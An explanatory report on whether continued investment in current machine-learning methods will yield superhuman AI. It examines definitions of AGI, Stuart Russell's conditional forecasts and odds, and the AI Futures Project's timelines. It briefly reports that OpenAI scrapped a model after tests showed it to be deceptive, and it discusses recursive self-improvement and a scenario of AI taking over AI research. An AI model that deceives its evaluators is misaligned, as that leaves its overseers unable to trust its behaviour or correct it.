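# Will continued investment in current machine-learning methods produce machines far more capable than humans? The expert disagreement

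## Current machine-learning methods, and what it would mean to exceed humans

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computers acquire abilities from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems use one family of machine-learning methods, and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to enlarge and improve these systems. Many of the largest AI organisations openly aim to build machines that match people at every kind of mental work, and some aim to exceed them. Experts disagree about whether this investment will produce such machines, how soon, and whether someone must first find a different way to build them.

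### How developers build and run a model

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by an adjustable strength, combines the results and passes a number on. These strengths are called parameters, or weights, and engineers do not set them by hand. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In a network that processes images, the early layers learn to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Most leading models use a design called the transformer, in which an "attention" mechanism picks out the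 parts of the input that matter most to one another.

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text or other data in a collection that covers much of the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Reliably predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook requires some knowledge of chemistry, so a model acquires a great deal of general knowledge by learning to predict such a wide range of material.

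The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Sometimes the score reflects which answers human judges prefer. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often do the scoring by checking the final answer or running the code. Automatic scoring is cheap and its results are hard to dispute, but it needs tasks with checkable answers, which is one reason experts disagree about how far the gains will spread beyond those fields.

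Once training ends, the parameters normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Developers found that a model often does better if it works through intermediate steps before it answers, which uses more inference compute, the calculation a model performs while answering. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives high up until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once gave "a sugar cube", while one that wrote out its reasoning went through a pencil, a candle and coffee beans before correctly answering "coffee".

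Developers can also turn a model into an agent by surrounding it with software, called scaffolding, that lets it browse the web, run programs, keep notes and work through many steps towards a goal. An agent's notes can preserve information from one day to the next, but its parameters do not change unless developers train the model again. People gain lasting knowledge and skills all the time, and sceptics often point out that models do not do this while in use. This ability is called continual learning.

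"Current methods" means the combination of large neural networks, training on data, reinforcement learning, and longer computation when answering. The term also covers ordinary refinements of these methods, but not a different principle of learning.

### What the money buys

Companies spend the most on compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, counted in arithmetic operations. They buy chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run them. The supply of electricity limits how many chips can run at once. Companies use the chips to train new models, serve customers and run experiments. According to Bengio and colleagues, research and development makes up most of AI companies' spending on compute, so experiments account for much of the money that outsiders describe as going into bigger models.

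More training compute allows a larger network, more data or more reinforcement learning. Improving AI by increasing model size, data and compute is called scaling. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate a model's prediction error to these quantities. More inference compute lets a model reason longer about a hard problem, or lets many copies of it work on the problem together.

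Investment also funds data and research. Companies collect and clean text, pay workers to label examples and grade answers, and use other models to generate training data. Researchers develop methods that reach the same performance with less compute, or better performance with the same compute, which is called algorithmic progress. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) attribute most of this progress to many small changes, and much less of it to breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer.

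The same study roughly estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms make each unit of compute go about three times as far. The product is 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Only the 2.5 comes directly from decisions to spend more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds another factor of three for improvements made after pretraining, such as better reasoning and use of tools, but that number rests on an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic. Tenfold growth in effective compute doesn't imply tenfold growth in capability, and one of the main disagreements among experts is how much more capable it makes AI.

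### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across essentially all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all of them. Physical skills don't count as cognitive tasks, so a machine could meet either definition without being able to plaster a wall.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ widely. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult, which they note is a lower bar than matching the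 specialised know-how of a whole economy. Genewein and colleagues set the bar at the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks. Many expert surveys ask instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

These choices can move a forecast by years. In September 2026, with the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Brockman gave no definition or test. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and expects it in two to three years, Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now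 Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models because they could do things nobody had trained them to do, Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. The three could agree on what Astra can and cannot do and still disagree about when AGI arrives.

The term "superintelligence" has a similar problem. A machine with expert skill in every field would surpass any living person, since nobody is an expert in everything, yet it might not beat the best specialist in any one field. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard, requiring a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so in a tenth of the time or less. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve, and people with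 access to a superintelligence could match it by asking it for help.

### Why "more capable than humans" is hard to state

A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless at everything else, so how well a machine performs has to be measured separately from how wide a range of tasks it can do. Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework grades systems on both. The distinction is easy to apply to a calculator but harder to apply to a model that can do almost anything to some degree, because such a model does some tasks brilliantly and others badly.

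Researchers call this pattern "jagged". The term became popular through a 2023 experiment with management consultants, in which AI substantially improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) stresses that users cannot tell from good average performance where the next failure will come.

Averages can also hide large differences between abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten mental abilities, each worth ten points. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 57 out of 100, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have passed that total, but a system with 57 points spread evenly would be a very different machine from GPT-5. Burnell and colleagues therefore propose a profile in place of a single score. They would give the same tasks to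 machines and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report, for each of ten faculties, what share of the people the machine beats. This method is better suited to testing whether AI matches ordinary adults than to testing for superintelligence, because a sample of the public will contain few of the world's best mathematicians or negotiators. Burnell and colleagues themselves would want further scrutiny of a machine that reached the 99th percentile on everything.

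The unevenness has become harder to describe as models have improved. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 against a modest definition of AGI, namely being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) reports that the model worked out how to control an obscure miniature keyboard and wrote six games for it at the first attempt. When asked to recreate a demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, it produced an accurate but joyless version. It did not notice such faults itself, but it could fix them within minutes once Mollick pointed them out. He concluded that the model was "almost" AGI. A few examples chosen by one person cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that the remaining weaknesses may lie in taste and judgement,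 which are difficult to test.

It is also unclear how much of the software around a model should count as part of the machine. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent must explore unfamiliar environments and infer its own goals, AGI Society lists two scores for GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% with the testers' standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Burnell and colleagues would judge the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They accept the awkward result that a model then becomes more intelligent when someone writes better software for it.

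Some researchers think comparing machines with humans is a mistake. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that human intelligence is not general. They say evolution shaped people for a narrow set of tasks, and people cannot see which abilities they lack. By this argument, even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of these, and propose measuring machines by how quickly they learn new tasks. Their objection to the word "general" is fair, but it is less relevant to whether machines will surpass people, a question that makes sense even if people are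 specialists.

Because AI abilities are jagged, a system could surpass every living mathematician and programmer, with large consequences, and still not meet the definition of AGI if it cannot learn on the job. By the time a system's weakest ability reaches the human level, many of its other abilities will probably be far above it, so the first AGI may be partly superhuman.

### Three versions of the question

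"Will current methods get there?" can mean at least three things, even after everyone has agreed on what "there" is.

- Is scaling alone enough? This holds the recipe fixed and adds only compute, data and size.
- Are current methods enough with ordinary refinements? This allows the steady improvements that researchers already make, such as better training tasks, longer reasoning and better tools.
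- Will the present research effort succeed by any route? This allows new ideas too, including a different principle of learning.

A hypothetical expert, Dr Lind, might give superintelligence by 2040 a 3% chance through scaling alone, 40% through current methods with refinements, and 80% through the whole research effort. These estimates are consistent because each category includes everything in the previous one and more, so the probability can only stay level or rise. One newspaper could truthfully report that Lind thinks scaling will fail, and another that Lind expects superintelligence within fifteen years. Readers of both would think the reports described two experts who disagree.

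Suppose that Lind's 80% forecast is conditional on continued investment, and that Lind sees a 70% chance of that investment continuing. If the chance of success without it is 30%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30%, or 65%. Quoting the 80% without its condition would therefore overstate Lind's confidence. The budgets that pay for larger models also pay researchers to look for alternatives, so the investment could succeed even if the methods it now mostly supports do not.

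The borders between the versions are somewhat blurry. Most people would call continual learning a refinement if it came from better notes and frequent retraining. Many would call it a new idea if it took a new rule for changing a network's parameters during use, though some would still call it deep learning. AI that does research blurs the borders further. Current methods might produce a system that falls short of superintelligence but discovers the principle that leads to it, in which case both enthusiasts for current methods and sceptics could claim to have been right. This would be one form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research better.

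Most experts fall into three broad groups. Some expect current methods, with ordinary refinements, to produce superhuman AI within a few years. Others think these methods lack something essential, and that machines far beyond human ability will require new ideas. A third group expects AI to keep improving but to change the world gradually, as people and institutions adopt it. Someone who expects gradual change can also think that current methods will produce very capable machines, since a hospital or a court may take years to reorganise itself around a machine, however capable it is.

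## What Stuart Russell predicts, and on what conditions

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks, as sceptics do, that current methods lack something essential. He is also close to certain that somebody will eventually build artificial general intelligence, which makes him sound like the executives whose spending he criticises. The two views are compatible, but headlines tend to omit the conditions that connect them.

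Russell was born in Britain and joined the Berkeley faculty in 1986. More than 1,500 universities use *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, according to *It's time to get rid of the CEO* (Bomke 2026), an interview for the German business newspaper Handelsblatt. In 2016 he founded a Berkeley research centre on AI safety (Bove 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). He signed the March 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause in advanced AI development and an October 2025 letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until developers can build it safely. As a campaigner for regulation, he has a motive to stress how powerful AI could become, but his best-known figure implies that AI companies will probably fail to deliver what they have promised their investors.

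### What he said

Russell gave his clearest forecast on 4 December 2025 in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, an interview with Steven Bartlett on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO. Asked whether AGI would arrive in the coming decades, he replied, "I think it's virtually certain, unless something else intervenes like a nuclear war". He added that people might refrain from building it, but thought that would be "extraordinarily difficult".

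Russell forecast AGI in "the coming decades" when he spoke to Bartlett, and did not name the spending as the cause. The claim that present spending will produce machines far beyond human intelligence is stronger than what he said then or in his main interviews over the next six months. When Bartlett read out the dates that AI executives had given, most of them within about five years, Russell said he thought it would take longer. The episode's title nevertheless gives 2030 as a possible "point of no return".

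Russell's claim that machines will far surpass people is older. In *Chapter 3. STUART J. RUSSELL*, part of a 2018 book of interviews, Ford quotes him as saying that once an AGI gets past a kindergarten reading level, "it will shoot beyond anything that any human being has ever done". A machine that understood what it read could read everything and would know far more than any person. This claim is also conditional, because it assumes that an AGI already exists. Russell therefore predicts that AGI will come unless something stops it, and that once an AGI can read, it will soon surpass people.

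He also uses a demanding definition of AGI. In the Handelsblatt interview he described it as systems at least equal to humans in every dimension, and he told Bartlett that such systems should be able to operate robots. The usual definition covers only cognitive tasks, so a machine could meet it without meeting Russell's.

### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if some condition holds, such as nothing getting in the way. An unconditional forecast also accounts for the chance that the condition fails. For example, if Russell means 95% by "virtually certain", and there is a 20% chance that war or deliberate restraint prevents AGI, the unconditional forecast is 0.8 × 95%, or 76%. Russell gave no figure for either exception, and he offered nuclear war only as an example, so other disasters might count too.

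The exception for restraint is odd, because Russell spends much of his time trying to bring that restraint about. If governments banned AGI next year and it never arrived, his forecast would not have failed. The exception makes sense in a warning, but it makes the forecast very hard to score, especially as "the coming decades" has no end date.

Competition makes Russell doubt that people will hold back. Bove reports that at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell said he believed the heads of the main AI companies all wanted to "disarm", but that investors would remove any who did so alone. In December 2025 he told the Times journalist Damian Whitworth that one chief executive had told him only government regulation could stop the race, and that governments would not act without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl (Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent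 AI. But we don’t understand the risks*). In May 2026 Russell testified as an expert witness for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He told the court that the first company to develop AGI "would have a very big advantage" and that its lead would keep growing, SecurityWeek reports. If investors believe that, they will stop funding a company that slows down.

### From the textbook to the boom

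Russell has doubted that existing methods will lead to AGI for about as long as he has worried about AGI itself. The first edition of the textbook, in the mid-1990s, ended with a chapter that asked what would happen if the field succeeded. He told Bomke that he then thought dangerous systems were a very long way off and that researchers would find ways to prevent the risks once they became visible. During a sabbatical in Paris from 2012 to 2014, he concluded that the field still had no roadmap to AGI but that one might be taking shape, and he began to work on how people could keep control.

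His 2019 book *Human Compatible* is mainly about that problem. It proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want, and so have a reason to ask, to defer and to let people switch them off. The book also argues that AGI still needs several conceptual breakthroughs, including a real grasp of language and common sense, and the ability to build new knowledge on old. Russell declines to predict when they will come, and uses an example from physics to explain why. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and within about a day thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which physicists could not have predicted by extrapolating a trend.

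Both halves of Russell's view also appear in *The Future of AI*, his lecture slides from 2021. The slides include Alan Turing's expectation that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and a 2017 warning from the AI researcher François Chollet that many applications were out of reach for deep learning, even with vast amounts of labelled data. The slides predate ChatGPT and the present level of spending, so Russell did not adopt his doubts about scaling in response to the boom.

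In 2021 Russell told Whitworth that his worry was not a "visceral fear" and compared it to his feelings about climate change. When asked again in December 2025, he said the danger "feels quite a lot closer."

### How money could buy what scaling cannot

Before the New Delhi summit, Russell said he has "never really bought into this scaling argument" (*AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*). He told Bartlett that the world may already have a thousand times more computing power than AGI needs. He thinks researchers lack an understanding of how to build it. He told Handelsblatt that language models began in 1913 as a way of predicting the next word, and that for most of their history nobody considered them a foundation for intelligence. He thinks that reasoning models, which work through many possible steps before answering, come closer to AGI but probably still fall short.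 He declined to say what the missing ideas might be when asked.

Russell's main evidence in *Stuart Russell* (2026), a written summary of a February podcast interview, is about sample efficiency, or how few examples a learner needs. By his estimate, a person can learn from four or five examples what a current system might need four or five billion to learn. He suspects the cause is that developers are training circuits when they should be building something more like programs. He compares the industry to engineers who see that a steam generator the size of a living room works and simply keep enlarging it until they have a power station.

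Someone can believe all this and still expect the investment to lead to superhuman machines, because the money also pays for research. Russell does not lay out the steps of this argument in one place, but he gives most of them across his interviews. Companies and investors expect an enormous prize for whoever builds AGI first, so they spend enormous sums. The money attracts talented people and buys chips for their experiments. This lets them try more ideas, including some that depart from current methods. One or more of those ideas may be the missing breakthroughs that make AGI possible.

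The argument depends mostly on the step from more attempts to a breakthrough. Funding many projects can make a breakthrough likely even when each project is unlikely to succeed. For example, if 100 independent research efforts each have a 1% chance of finding a particular breakthrough in the next few years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The 63% figure assumes that the 100 efforts are independent, and Russell himself gives a reason to doubt this. According to *Stuart Russell*, he is most surprised that nearly everyone in the industry is pursuing the same strategy despite the trillions of dollars at stake. He thinks investors prefer to bet on scaling because technology companies are good at it. A hundredfold increase in funding does not produce a hundredfold increase in original ideas. If the 100 efforts amount to only ten different ideas, the chance of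 success drops from 63% to about 10%.

The number of breakthroughs needed also matters, and Russell thinks AGI is several major ones away. If it needs three, and each has a 63% chance of arriving in time, the chance that all three do is 0.63³, or 25%. Russell gave Handelsblatt the same figure. He did not derive it this way, but the calculation shows how someone could be fairly hopeful about each breakthrough and still think AGI unlikely in the time available.

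A breakthrough might carry machines well past the human level because, by Russell's estimate, far more computing power exists than the right method would need. If that method needs a thousandth of existing compute, whoever finds it could immediately run it much faster, or in a great many copies, in data centres built for methods that Russell considers inadequate. This depends on his thousandfold figure, for which he gave Bartlett no calculation. If the method needed most of the world's chips to match one person, machines would take over human work much more slowly.

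### The 25/75 split

At a conference in Munich in January 2026, Russell told Handelsblatt that it was very hard to predict whether the new ideas would come. His gut feeling was that there was about a 25% chance of the breakthroughs happening before the investment bubble burst. He put the chance of the bubble bursting first at 75%, because he thought AI at its present level of ability would not bring in enough revenue and profit to justify the investment. He had given Whitworth the same 75% estimate a month earlier.

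These are odds on a race between two events. The 25% is often the only number in sight, and a hurried reader could take it for Russell's probability of AGI. It isn't, because he also expects somebody to build AGI eventually if the bubble bursts, as he told Whitworth. What he has not given is the chance of AGI within any particular period after a crash, and the overall forecast depends heavily on that number. If the breakthroughs lead to AGI whenever they win the race, the sum is:

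overall chance = 25% + 75% × (chance of AGI after a crash)

| Chance of AGI in the coming decades if the bubble bursts first | Overall chance of AGI in the coming decades |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 33% | 50% |
| 67% | 75% |
| 93% | 95% |

Only the bottom row fits what he told Bartlett. If "virtually certain" means about 95%, Russell must think AGI is about 93% likely even after a crash, again leaving aside war and restraint. About 70 of the 95 percentage points come from futures in which the present boom has failed. His confidence in AGI therefore rests mainly on a belief that people will keep trying, through busts as well as booms, until they succeed, and much less on the current wave of investment.

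Russell also gives no estimate of how long a crash would delay progress, though he told Whitworth that he hoped for "a decade of respite", which he would want researchers to use to redirect the technology towards safe designs. In remarks to the Financial Times, reported by The Decoder, he compared such a crash to the AI winter of the 1980s, when AI systems failed to make money and funding dried up. Investors "all run for the exits as fast as they can", he said. The field recovered from that winter, which supports his view that a crash would not be the end, but the recovery took many years.

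Russell's 25% and 75% also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for other outcomes. Companies might earn enough from current methods to justify their spending, without a crash or the kind of breakthrough Russell has in mind. Share prices might collapse while the richest companies, or governments, kept paying for research. Breakthroughs might also arrive but take years to lead to AGI, with a crash in between. A fuller forecast would give each of these outcomes some probability, which would lower the 25%, the 75% or both.

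Russell is wary of other people's gut feelings. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his pre-trial testimony from December 2025, in which he discussed a widely cited estimate of a 25% risk that AI will cause human extinction. He said he did not know where the number came from, other than that it was the best guess of the person who gave it. Russell's own 25% could also be called a best guess, but it measures something quite different. The two numbers are easy to confuse because he often mentions both in the same interview.

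### Fifty Manhattan Projects

Russell compares the scale of AI investment with that of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He usually says AI spending is 50 times larger, but the figures printed beside that ratio vary, and some imply a different one.

Russell explained to Bartlett how he calculated that AGI's budget would be 50 times the cost of the Manhattan Project. The project cost about $20 billion in 2025 dollars, and the budget for AGI would be $1 trillion in 2026. *Stuart Russell* gives the "50 times" alongside an investment of about $3 trillion, which would make the ratio 150. The $3 trillion probably covers the three years from 2026 to 2028, at about $1 trillion a year. Whitworth gives different figures, £3 trillion by 2028 and $26 billion for the bomb. The pound sign may be a mistake, since the other reports have $3 trillion.

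| AI spending | Manhattan Project | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion in 2026 (The Diary Of A CEO) | $20 billion | 50 |
| $3 trillion over 2026–2028 (*Stuart Russell*) | $20 billion | 150 |
| $3 trillion | $26 billion (Whitworth) | about 115 |
| £3 trillion, or roughly $4 trillion (Whitworth) | $26 billion | about 150 |
| $600 billion in 2026, United States only (Bove) | $20 billion | 30 |

The "50 times" figure compares one year of AI spending with the Manhattan Project's total over several years. Comparing the two totals gives a ratio of more than 100, so in that respect Russell understates his case. But he also overstates it, because what he calls the budget for AGI includes data centres that will spend much of their time answering customers' questions, whereas the Manhattan Project had one purpose. The comparison also adjusts for inflation but not for economic growth, and today's economy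 can afford far larger projects than the economy of the 1940s could. AI spending is dozens of times larger, and possibly more than a hundred times, but the figures don't support a much more exact estimate.

The comparison is a good measure of expense, but it doesn't help much in estimating the odds of success. Physicists had already discovered fission and understood how a chain reaction would work by the time the American government began to spend heavily on the bomb, so the money went to engineering. Szilard's idea, the kind of insight that Russell thinks AI still lacks, had come years earlier and cost almost nothing.

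### Whether he changed his mind in 2026

Russell said in January and February 2026, as he had in December, that AGI needed breakthroughs, that investors would probably lose patience first, and that the usefulness of existing systems was in doubt. In May he testified in court about risk and competition. He told the jury of a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety", according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026).

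In June Russell described AI's existing abilities differently. In his Guardian article *Will it take a ‘Chernobyl-scale disaster’ for us to regulate AI?*, he pointed to signs of recursive self-improvement at Anthropic and argued that the company's programming tool, Claude Code, was already speeding up AI research. In an interview that month with the German magazine Der Spiegel, summarised in osna.fm's *AI Apocalypse Warning*, he called for a pause in development because working out the necessary safeguards might take up to a decade. He saw only three long-run futures: completely safe AI, no AI, or extinction. He still spoke conditionally about what would follow if systems became fundamentally more capable than humans. In the autumn, OpenAI scrapped a model named GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it to be deceptive. Russell commented, "I think it's about time", according to The Information's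 *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

In these later statements, Russell changes his assessment of AI's usefulness, which is one input to his forecast, but he does not revise the 25/75 split or put a date on AGI. In December he called the evidence for AI's usefulness "pretty mixed", even for routine programming. In January he told Handelsblatt that experiments had shown productivity gains of 20% or 30%, but that many came from companies with an interest in the result, while some independent studies found that programmers felt more productive but weren't. In February he suggested that the gains might be illusory. Four months later he warned that an AI programming tool had sped up AI research.

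The earlier doubts were a fair reading of the studies published by early 2026, which had all tested older tools. But they were a poor guide to the tools people were about to use, and Russell's own article is good evidence of that. If AI helps researchers try more ideas, the breakthroughs he is waiting for should come sooner, and the 25% in his forecast should rise. He has not said whether he thinks it has.

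Russell's remark to Whitworth about a plateau has held up less well. In December 2025 he said of large language models that "we may have reached pretty much the plateau", because developers had used up all the high-quality text. But in 2026 Anthropic reported that the length of the tasks its models could reliably complete alone was doubling roughly every four months, or growing about eightfold a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The jump from GPT-5 to the models that led Mollick to write "almost" AGI in November 2026 is also inconsistent with a plateau.

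Russell's remark may still be right in a narrower sense. He was speaking of models that learn from text, and ordinary text could be running short without progress having stalled, because developers have found other ways to improve these models, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. But anyone who heard "plateau" in December 2025 and expected the next year's models to be much like the last year's would have been wrong.

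Fast progress does not refute Russell's central claim that current methods cannot reach AGI without new ideas, because a method can improve quickly and still have a ceiling. But it does weaken one reason for believing in a ceiling, which was that its effects had already begun to show. It also makes the outcome missing from his 25/75 split more plausible, because models that keep improving may earn enough to keep investors interested without any new principle of learning.

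The bubble, if it is one, has not burst so far, despite his warnings. On 20 November 2026, Kennedy (2026) still described a burst as a possibility in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, which was addressed partly to people who had just bought shares in Anthropic. Russell never said when the bubble would burst, so ten months without a crash is only weak evidence against him.

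## The view that current methods will reach superhuman AI within a few years

Some forecasters and AI executives disagree with Russell that current methods will hit a ceiling. They think these methods, with ordinary refinements, will produce machines that outperform the best human experts within about five years, and a few think this could happen in 2027. If something is still missing, they expect AI to help find it. In November 2026, several of them moved their forecasts earlier after METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that research inside Anthropic had sped up sharply.

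### The argument

People put the case in different ways, but most versions share these steps:

1. The supply of compute and the efficiency of algorithms have both grown steadily for at least a decade.
2. The capability of AI systems has grown with them.
3. Critics have often named an ability that models lacked, and models have often acquired it soon afterwards.
4. AI has begun to do AI research, which should make progress faster.
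5. So either current methods are enough to reach superhuman AI, or AI will help to discover whatever else it takes.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. They also estimate that even if spending on hardware stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would cut the cost of a given piece of AI work at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten.

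Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better scaffolding would all keep improving AI capabilities through 2028. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he found that all four had done so up to that October, and that his projections for the end of 2026 had been too slow.

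Supporters of this view have a favourite example of models overtaking an objection, and it comes from mathematics. In 2024 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models with such broad knowledge could not connect ideas and discover something new. Models could then barely solve problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 a model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) also takes up a newer objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics.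 Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without either ability.

A list of objections that models have overcome makes current methods look better than they are, because it omits the objections that still hold. A common complaint in 2024 was that models lacked continual learning, and it remains common. Past progress is a good reason to doubt claims that models will never do some particular thing, but it doesn't prove that they will do everything.

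Patel cites Anthropic's report that its Claude models led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

The conclusion is hard to refute by pointing to an ability that AI lacks, because the conclusion allows for missing abilities. Even Russell's belief that AGI needs several breakthroughs is compatible with it, as long as machines can make those breakthroughs. Russell could answer that thousands of copies of one model may all have the same ideas, and so add much less variety than one would expect from their number.

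### Aschenbrenner's extrapolation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that compute and algorithms were each contributing about half an order of magnitude a year, for a combined gain of about tenfold. He added a further gain from "unhobbling", his term for removing limits on models, for example by giving them tools or time to reason. He argued that models had gone from the level of a preschool child to that of a clever high-school pupil in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In his view, another jump of that size would make AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and automated AI research could then lead to superintelligence by the end of the decade.

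His deadline has not passed, but his assumptions have held up well so far. Genewein and colleagues also estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year, and longer reasoning and better tools have brought large gains, as he expected. His predictions about work have been less accurate. He pictured AI that could join a company like a remote colleague and take over a whole job, but in November 2026 even people who share his general view said that models could not yet do this in most occupations.

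### The AI Futures Project

The most detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group whose best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, also used to work at OpenAI. The group became famous for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. *AI 2027* explains that 2027 was only the group's single most likely year for AGI, though many readers took the title as a prediction. The forecasters' medians were somewhat later, so they thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027.

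At first, AI progress was slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated it at about 65% of the predicted pace, then raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. By then the group's forecasts were already moving earlier. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). An Automated Coder is an AI so capable that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

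The largest change came on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two more demanding milestones:

- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** roughly, a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and can therefore automate all white-collar work.

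All the authors now think that SAR will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. TED-AI is a slightly lower bar than superintelligence because it has to beat the top experts, but not by a wide margin.

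METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026. They then estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways.

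| Method | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff at AI companies report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the growth in automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point of a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
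| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 (median) |

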